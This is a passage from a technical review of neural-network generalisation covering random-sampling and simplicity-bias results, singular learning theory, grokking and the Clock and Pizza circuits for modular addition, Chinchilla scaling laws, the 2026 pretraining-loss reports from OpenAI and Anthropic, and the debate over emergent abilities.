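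| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient methods generally shrinks as the training set grows. The difference in accuracy does shrink, but partly because every method gets closer to 100%. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that random sampling would catch up with gradient descent on ordinary data sets is therefore mixed.

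The volume hypothesis also suggests why more data leads to better networks. A network trained on a large data set usually fits any small subset of it too, so SGD could in principle have found that network from the subset alone. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) suggests that SGD finds worse networks instead because, when there are few examples, they take up much more of the parameter space. Additional examples rule out many of these worse networks.

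### Simple functions take up more of the parameter space

Random networks can generalise only if random parameters tend to produce suitable functions. A classifier that takes seven bits has $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions it might compute. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that random parameters produce some of these functions many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that the common ones are simple, meaning that they have short descriptions.

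Chris Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that SGD finds each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling does when only the networks that fit the data are kept. Their approximation assumes infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein's results show that it can fail for small finite ones. Mingard and colleagues (2025) later found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. When they made the networks "chaotic", so that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, the bias towards simple functions weakened and the networks generalised worse.

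The preference for simple functions depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss function, but could not reproduce it with an architecture they had designed to lack this preference. This supports a narrower form of the volume hypothesis, in which random networks that fit the data generalise when the architecture makes suitable functions common.

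### How one small network accounts for a large volume

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises if a small network, which they call the teacher, produces all the labels. Let $p$ be the probability that a random large network computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and check stops after about $1/p$ attempts at most, on average, because any copy of the teacher fits the data. In effect, the method chooses from about $1/p$ functions, all drawn without looking at the data, and the finite-class argument applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is below $\epsilon$ once

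$$n > \frac{\ln(1/p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

To see why $p$ can be fairly large, take a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no biases. It has 101,000 weights, and each can take one of 16 values, including zero. Suppose the teacher has only five hidden units. We can copy it into the large network as follows:

1. Give five of the hidden units the teacher's incoming weights, which fixes 500 weights.
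2. Give those five units the teacher's outgoing weights, and set the outgoing weights of the other 995 units to zero. This fixes another 1,000.
3. Choose the remaining 99,500 weights freely, since they lead only to units that have no effect on the output.

Random weights match the 1,500 fixed values with probability $16^{-1500}$, so $\ln(1/p)$ is at most about 4,160. About 41,700 examples are therefore enough for an error below 10% at 95% confidence. Counting all the settings of the large network instead would give a bound of about 2.8 million examples.

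The theorem also limits what fraction of the networks that fit the data generalise badly. With 50,000 examples in this case, fewer than one in $10^{60}$ of them have an error of 10% or more, except on very unlucky training sets. In terms of the countable-hypothesis bound, the architecture provides a prior that gives simple functions large weights.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The argument fails for continuous weights, because the chance of matching even one exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026) solve this in *Deep lifts* by letting each copied weight vary within a short interval. They draw a network uniformly at random from all ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ that have every weight between $-M$ and $M$ and fit the training data to within a tolerance $\tau$. They assume that some smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, matches the true function to within $\tau/2$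 for every possible input.

Each copy uses $w$ units in each layer to imitate the small network. Strongly negative biases and very small weights from the imitating units switch off the other units. The weights leaving the switched-off units can then take any value, so only about $k = (w+1)WD$ parameters are restricted. If each of these can take values in at least a fraction $1/q$ of its range, the copies fill at least a fraction $q^{-k}$ of the parameter space.

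Now call a network bad if its output is off by more than $\tau$ on a share $t$ or more of new inputs. The chance that it fits $n$ independent examples is at most $(1-t)^n \le e^{-tn}$. On average, bad networks that fit the data therefore fill at most $e^{-tn}$ of the space, and their share of all networks that fit is at most about

$$\frac{e^{-tn}}{q^{-k}} = e^{k\ln q - tn}.$$

This is tiny once $tn$ is well above $k \ln q$. Changes to early weights can grow as they pass through later layers, so the intervals must be narrower for deeper small networks, and $\ln q$ can grow in proportion to $d$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error rate is then at most of order

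$$\frac{wdWD}{n}.$$

With $w = 5$, $d = 2$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 100,000. The large network has about 9 million parameters, and its VC dimension is of order 90 million. The bound is a big improvement, but it is still informative only with well over 100,000 examples, and it gets worse as the network grows.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change $m$ of the training labels by a bounded amount. The sampled network must fit these wrong labels as well. The proof adds narrow bumps to the small network, each of which corrects its output at one altered example and almost nowhere else. If the inputs are sufficiently spread out, $M$ is large enough and the large network has enough spare width, the error rate is at most of order

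$$\frac{W(wD+m)d}{n}.$$

So a network can fit some wrong labels without losing accuracy elsewhere. But the guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of noise. With the same sizes as before, the bound's term for wrong labels is 2,000 times the fraction of wrong labels, so the bound guarantees nothing if more than one label in 2,000 is wrong.

Both theorems assume that a small network explains the data, and nobody has shown that one exists for photographs or text. The compressed CIFAR-10 network that Lotfi and colleagues certified fitted its training images poorly. The theorems show that an architecture can be enough for generalisation under these assumptions, but because they concern random sampling, they do not explain why SGD did so much better in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

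### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss is bowl-shaped in all $k$ parameters, $\lambda = k/2$. A smaller $\lambda$ means that more parameter settings reach a very low loss.

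For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, with both weights between −1 and 1, $\lambda = 1$ and the area where the loss is below 0.0001 is about 0.0003. For the loss $(w_1w_2)^2$, with the same limits on the weights, $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and the area is about 0.22, some 700 times larger. This second loss belongs to a tiny two-layer network that should output zero, which it does whenever either weight is zero. Much of the area lies around the point where the two lines of perfect solutions cross. The curvature at that point is zero in every direction, so it cannot be used to measure the area. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an essay on the theory, therefore objects to explaining generalisation by broad basins alone.

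Watanabe proved that the learning coefficient $\lambda$ determines how well Bayesian prediction generalises. Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit the data. If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected excess loss is about $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For a bowl-shaped loss with a million parameters, $\lambda$ is 500,000, but a network with many equivalent parameter settings can have a much smaller $\lambda$.

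Researchers can calculate $\lambda$ exactly only for simple models. Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate it around a trained network, and checked the estimates against known values for deep linear networks. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured it while training small transformers, and found that it changed in stages as the models learned new kinds of structure. Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes by a different method and found that solutions that generalised poorly took up less of the parameter space. These measurements come from trained networks, so they do not predict generalisation from the architecture and data alone.

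*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that an explanation of generalisation must account for where a network's preference for low-complexity functions comes from. The learning coefficient measures how many parameters give nearly the same function, so a small value does not explain why that function suits real data. Watanabe's theorem averages over all parameters, but SGD follows a single path through them, so applying the theorem to ordinary training requires an argument that the path ends where the average would predict.

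## Modular addition, where the learned rule can be read from the weights

A learning coefficient describes a trained network with one number, which doesn't show what the network computes. Researchers have worked out from the weights what rule small transformers learn when trained on arithmetic with remainders. These networks often memorise their training examples first and generalise much later, so researchers can also watch the general solution replace the memorised one.

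### Generalisation long after memorisation

Addition modulo a prime $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$, so $5 + 4 = 2$ modulo 7. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for modular addition, division and other operations, and tested them on the rest. They represented each number as a separate symbol, which gave the network no information about the numbers' size or order.

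The best-known result in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is for division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network fitted the training half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only after nearly a million. The paper introduced the name grokking for this delayed generalisation. Someone who stopped training when the training error reached zero would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

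The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough, and mostly disappeared with more data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, training on 25% of the table instead of 30% made the median delay roughly five to eight times longer.

Weight decay helps networks generalise but isn't always necessary. Power and colleagues left it out of the division experiment to show how late generalisation can begin. On the rearrangement task, adding weight decay let the network generalise within a fixed training budget on less than half the data needed with most other changes they tried.

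### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They then worked out from the weights and activations how the network adds, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability.

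The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $u = 2\pi k a/p$, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. The whole number $k$ is the frequency. If $v$ is the angle for $b$, the network combines the two with the identities

$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(u+v) &= \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v,\\
\sin(u+v) &= \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v.
\end{aligned}$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

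Take $5 + 4$ modulo 7 with $k = 1$. Each step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The identities give

$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(u+v) &= (-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) = -0.223,\\
\sin(u+v) &= (-0.975)(-0.901) + (-0.223)(-0.434) = 0.975.
\end{aligned}$$

That point is at 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates for this frequency and for $k = 2$.

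| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Using more frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others. Modulo 113, with a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

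### Testing the reading

The weights and activations had the periodic patterns that this rule implies, but the network might not have been using them. To test this, Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, replacing or removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss. Random guessing gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
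| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | $0.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the sine and cosine signals for the five frequencies | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those signals and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. The network does slightly better when only the signals the rule needs are kept, and worse than guessing when those signals are removed.

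Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. They measured the restricted loss, which is the loss when only those frequencies contribute to the output, and the excluded loss, which is the training loss when those frequencies are removed. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the final frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network gradually came to rely on the rule, even for pairs it had already memorised. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

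So the sudden improvement in test accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. The researchers could not have used these measures to predict it, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that such measures are usually derived from a finished network in this way, and that they have worked most completely for grokking.

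### Other networks add differently

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the architecture can produce a different rule. They call Nanda and colleagues' rule the Clock. It multiplies values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$, which attention makes easy. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that they no longer depended on the input, the network instead averaged the two points on the circle and used the direction of the midpoint. They call this the Pizza. Its scores are

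$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The first factor is a weakness because when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and has no clear direction. Modulo 59 with $k = 1$, every score shrinks to under 3% of its full size when $a$ and $b$ are 29 apart. Using several circles compensates for this, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

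A good fit to a formula is weak evidence about which rule a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock's formulas explain 81% of the variation in the outputs of an idealised Pizza, which follows a different rule. A better test is whether the score of the correct answer depends on $a - b$.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more general method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. In the worked example, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. By its formula, four random frequencies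 modulo 113 have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer ahead of all others by a tenth of its score. In trained transformers and multi-layer networks of several sizes, the number of frequencies learned grew roughly logarithmically with $p$. Whether this makes the Clock and the Pizza the same algorithm depends on how detailed a description we use.

### Why generalisation comes late

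*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, meaning parts of the network that each compute an answer. One memorises the training examples and the other applies a general rule. After the network fits every training example, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the correct answers, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore eventually favours the circuit that produces larger scores from the same weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient in this sense but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

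A network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but not to apply a general rule to them. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels with networks that had learned the trigonometric rule. There should then be a critical training-set size below which memorisation is more efficient, and they used this to predict an effect nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the whole addition table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, and this size was the same whatever the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 new networks ended with middling test accuracy, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it.

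*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to late feature learning. In this account, the network first fits the training data lazily, with nearly fixed features that suit the task badly, and finds better features only later. The main example is a quadratic function of $D$ inputs. With the initial features, the number of examples needed to learn it is proportional to $D^2$, but a network that learns features needs only about $D$. With 100 inputs, 1,000 examples may therefore be enough to generalise, but only after the features change.

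They could lengthen or remove the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which controls how lazily it trains. This worked even for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They also trained a network on modular addition with no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain that case as it stands, and suggest that the implicit regularisation of gradient descent may play the same role as weight decay.

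The two explanations mostly answer different questions. Efficiency explains which solution lasts. Ungrokking is good evidence for it, because late feature learning gives no obvious reason for a network to abandon a rule it already has. But Varma and colleagues do not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn, and lazy training is a plausible reason. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) mathematically derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slower phase that moves towards a solution with learned features.

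Neither explanation covers every case. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression, which has no features to learn. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which leftover weight on irrelevant inputs can limit test accuracy even when the useful coefficient is almost right. It warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. This seems right, and may be why *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) still finds no unified explanation.

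### Grokking in language models

Large language models see most of their training text about once, so they don't train for long on data they already fit. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a delay between memorisation and generalisation in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, and measured generalisation on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Grokking happened at different times for different groups of passages. Each group reached low loss at its own time, and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later, with longer delays for harder material.

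This is suggestive, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that low loss on a passage seen once may already reflect generalisation. They also had to fine-tune each saved version before testing it, and Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the delay may therefore not come from pretraining alone.

Muckatira and colleagues avoided fine-tuning by testing whether models with 35 to 130 million parameters preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For five of six kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. The sixth showed no delay. Splitting the sentences at random into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such large delays, but phrases that appear in the training text are likely to be more common, which may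 make them easier. The evidence supports a delay between learning familiar and unfamiliar examples of a skill, which is a weaker effect than the grokking seen in modular arithmetic.

### What reading a network establishes

The idealised Clock is provably right on every input. A score equals 1 only if $p$ divides $k(a+b-c)$. Since $p$ is prime and $k$ is smaller than $p$, this happens only when $c$ is the correct answer. Neither testing on a sample of inputs nor any of the generalisation bounds guarantees correctness on every input.

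The network follows the rule only approximately, so a proof that its answers are correct must also bound how far it departs from the rule. With only 12,769 input pairs, running the network on all of them is easier than writing such a proof. Reading the rule from the weights is still valuable because it explains why the answers are right, and the same approach might work where there are too many inputs to check.

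Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such readings to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. More faithful readings gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated through the proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, have since automated the search for circuits in vision models. They prove that the circuits are robust across continuous ranges of inputs, but this does not guarantee accuracy on new photographs.

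Researchers can read parts of some computations in large language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock. They supported this with experiments that altered the models' internal signals. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that language models instead do arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a partial account of some prompts is not enough to establish that a model will be right on others.

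Even a complete reading of the weights explains only a network that has already been trained. The same architecture memorises if it is trained on too little of the table, and Power and colleagues' networks never learned $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, even from 95% of its table. There has been some progress in predicting what training will produce. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, explains how the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. But such results depend on knowing the structure of the task, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs or text.

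Predictions of grokking are only approximate, even for modular arithmetic. Song and Ye used the speeds of memorising and of learning the rule to calculate that grokking on their task should stop at primes above about 168. Five of their networks still grokked at 173, 181 and 191.

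## Scaling laws in language models

Developers train a large language model on trillions of tokens and use most of them only once, whereas a network that learns modular addition trains on the same few thousand sums many thousands of times. Nearly every passage is therefore new to the language model. Its loss on a passage just before the update estimates its loss on unseen text, so the generalisation gap is small. These models are also not usually overparameterised. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

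So the original puzzle, why a model that could memorise its data does well on new data, mostly disappears. Two others replace it: why the loss on new text falls so regularly as models and data grow, and why a lower loss brings abilities that nobody trained for directly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 only to predict the next token, yet the model could translate sentences and add numbers after a few examples in its prompt. Prediction plausibly requires such skills, since a good guess at what follows "37 + 48 =" requires addition. But we can't tell from this how low the loss must be before a model can add.

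### The Chinchilla law

Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss follows a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used. With plenty of data, a model with $N$ parameters had a loss of about $(8.8 \times 10^{13}/N)^{0.076}$, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.4 times as large and the training text 1.9 times as long.

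Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models. They fitted the loss with a constant and two power-law terms, where $D$ is the number of training tokens:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The constant is an estimate of the loss of a perfect predictor, which is not zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

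By this formula, DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was too large for its training set. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on almost five times as much text. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the two models used about the same amount of computation. The last row of the table applies the formula to a model with the size and training length of the smallest Llama 3.

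| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Llama 3 size | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.949 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher, as predicted. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%. The last row shows why developers now often train small models for far longer than the formula recommends. The model in that row has almost the same predicted loss as Chinchilla but a ninth of the parameters, so it is much cheaper to run.

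Later work traced the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to details such as how they counted parameters and computation in small models, and how they set the learning rate. The Chinchilla fit also had problems. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper, refitted the law, and got a constant of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. With their exponents, halving the data term takes less than 7 times as much text, compared with 12 times in the original fit. Both curves go through much the same points, so the general shape of the law is much better established than its constants.

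### Where the exponents might come from

As Zhao notes, a scaling law can summarise how models behave without giving a complete causal mechanism. Several theories offer such a mechanism, and the best test of each is whether it predicts the scaling exponent before anyone trains the models.

One theory derives the scaling exponent from the dimension of the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a $d$-dimensional surface inside a much larger space, and a network with $N$ parameters divides this surface into about $N$ cells, each with a width of about $N^{-1/d}$. If the network fits a linear function in each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared, and the squared error is proportional to $N^{-4/d}$. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020) confirmed the exponent $4/d$ in small networks trained on artificial data whose dimension they controlled. For language, an exponent of 0.076 would mean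 about 53 dimensions. Estimates of dimension are unreliable when the dimension is that large, so the theory gives no dependable prediction for language models.

For kernel methods, the exponent comes from the eigenvalues. Suppose the part of the target along the $i$-th eigenvector has size $i^{-(1+a)}$, and $n$ examples are enough to learn roughly the first $n$ parts. The remaining error is the sum of everything after the $n$-th:

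$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

For a fixed kernel, we can measure the eigenvalues and the target in advance, so the theory makes a testable prediction, which has matched experiments with kernel regression and very wide networks. Language models learn their features, so there is no fixed kernel to measure. Blake Bordelon and colleagues found in a solvable model that feature learning can nearly double the scaling exponent on tasks to which the initial kernel is poorly suited.

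Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) instead treat knowledge as a long list of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and the model learns common skills first, then summing the frequencies of the unlearned skills gives a loss proportional to $n^{-a}$ after $n$ skills. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the parameter exponent is $a$. A model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, so the rarest skill learned from $D$ tokens has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/D$. Therefore $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+a)}$, and the data exponent is $a/(1+a)$, which is smaller than $a$.

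The theory does not give a value of $a$ for real text, because nobody has a list of the skills, but it predicts how the two exponents are related. Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 they found. The corrected fit has a parameter exponent of 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but its actual data exponent is 0.37. So the experiments roughly support the theory under the original fit but count against it under the corrected one.

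Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) were the first to calculate a data exponent for natural language from the text alone, in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $t$ between them, roughly as $t^{-\beta}$, and how quickly the excess uncertainty about the next token falls with the number $t$ of context tokens, as $t^{-\gamma}$.

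With $D$ tokens of training data, random fluctuations hide any correlation smaller than about $D^{-1/2}$. The model can therefore use context only up to the distance where $t^{-\beta} = D^{-1/2}$, which is $t = D^{1/(2\beta)}$. Substituting this into the second relation gives an excess loss proportional to $D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. If $\beta$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 0.4, for instance, the exponent would be 0.2. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions matched the results for small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles and on simple children's stories. This is the strongest result of its kind, although it covers only the data exponent. Nobody has tested it on the mixtures of text, code and AI-written material used to train the largest models.

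### The loss record of 2026

Developers rarely publish the pretraining loss of their best models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

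Most of the fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The exact ratio is uncertain, and METR puts it between about 4 and 10, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' data.

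With steady growth in computing power, a standard scaling law implies the opposite. If a developer divides computation $C$ optimally between parameters and data, both power-law terms shrink at the same rate. For Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, that rate is

$$C^{-\frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28}} \approx C^{-0.154}.$$

Increasing the computation tenfold then removes about 30% of the loss above the constant. If the loss starts 0.25 above the constant, three successive tenfold increases would lower it by 0.075, then 0.052, then 0.037. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, each year's improvement is smaller than the last.

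The acceleration doesn't refute the law, which relates loss to parameters and data for one method of training and one kind of text. OpenAI did not publish the size, training data or computation of its models, so we can't place them on any curve. It attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. gw (2026) gives a similar account in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. That seems the simplest explanation, though it relies partly on guesses about when each model was trained.

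Better methods change the law's constants. If a new technique lets a model learn as much from one token as it used to from three, the data term falls as if $D$ had tripled. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's losses in December 2026, and 机器之心 reports that he thinks algorithmic progress has recently accounted for most of the growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations each. Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, from roughly 0.018 a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. This acceleration was smaller than OpenAI's, and part of it may come from including an unreleased model at the end. The two companies use different test text and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

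Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5, the drop removed 35% of the avoidable loss, which would take about 16 times as much computation at the rate above. If it is 0.7, the drop removed 70%, which would take about 2,500 times as much. Larger training runs alone could provide the first increase, but almost certainly not the second.

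Some of the change could also be an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. That would affect comparisons with GPT-4, but it cannot explain the recent fall because the change came well before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact, which thezvi doubts. At least one other developer has also gone well below GPT-4's loss, which gives some reassurance. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 with the same test text and tokens.

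The record is therefore evidence more about the pace of research than about scaling laws. It does show that using such a law to forecast the loss of future models by date is risky, because the law doesn't predict how much computation developers will use or how much their methods will improve.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even if we could forecast a model's loss correctly, we wouldn't know what the model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. It calls these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, for example, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of the sums right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got about 80%.

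Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
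| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 90% |

As language models grow, a score that gives partial credit can improve steadily while an all-or-nothing score on the same task stays near zero and then shoots up. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers. When GPT-3's arithmetic was scored by the number of wrong digits, it improved smoothly with model size. The paper also showed that a suitably harsh measure can make ordinary image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

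This is a good explanation of many of the curves, and it is useful in practice because a researcher who tracks $p$ can see progress well before any whole answer is right. But the jump in the bottom row is still real for anyone who needs correct answers, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

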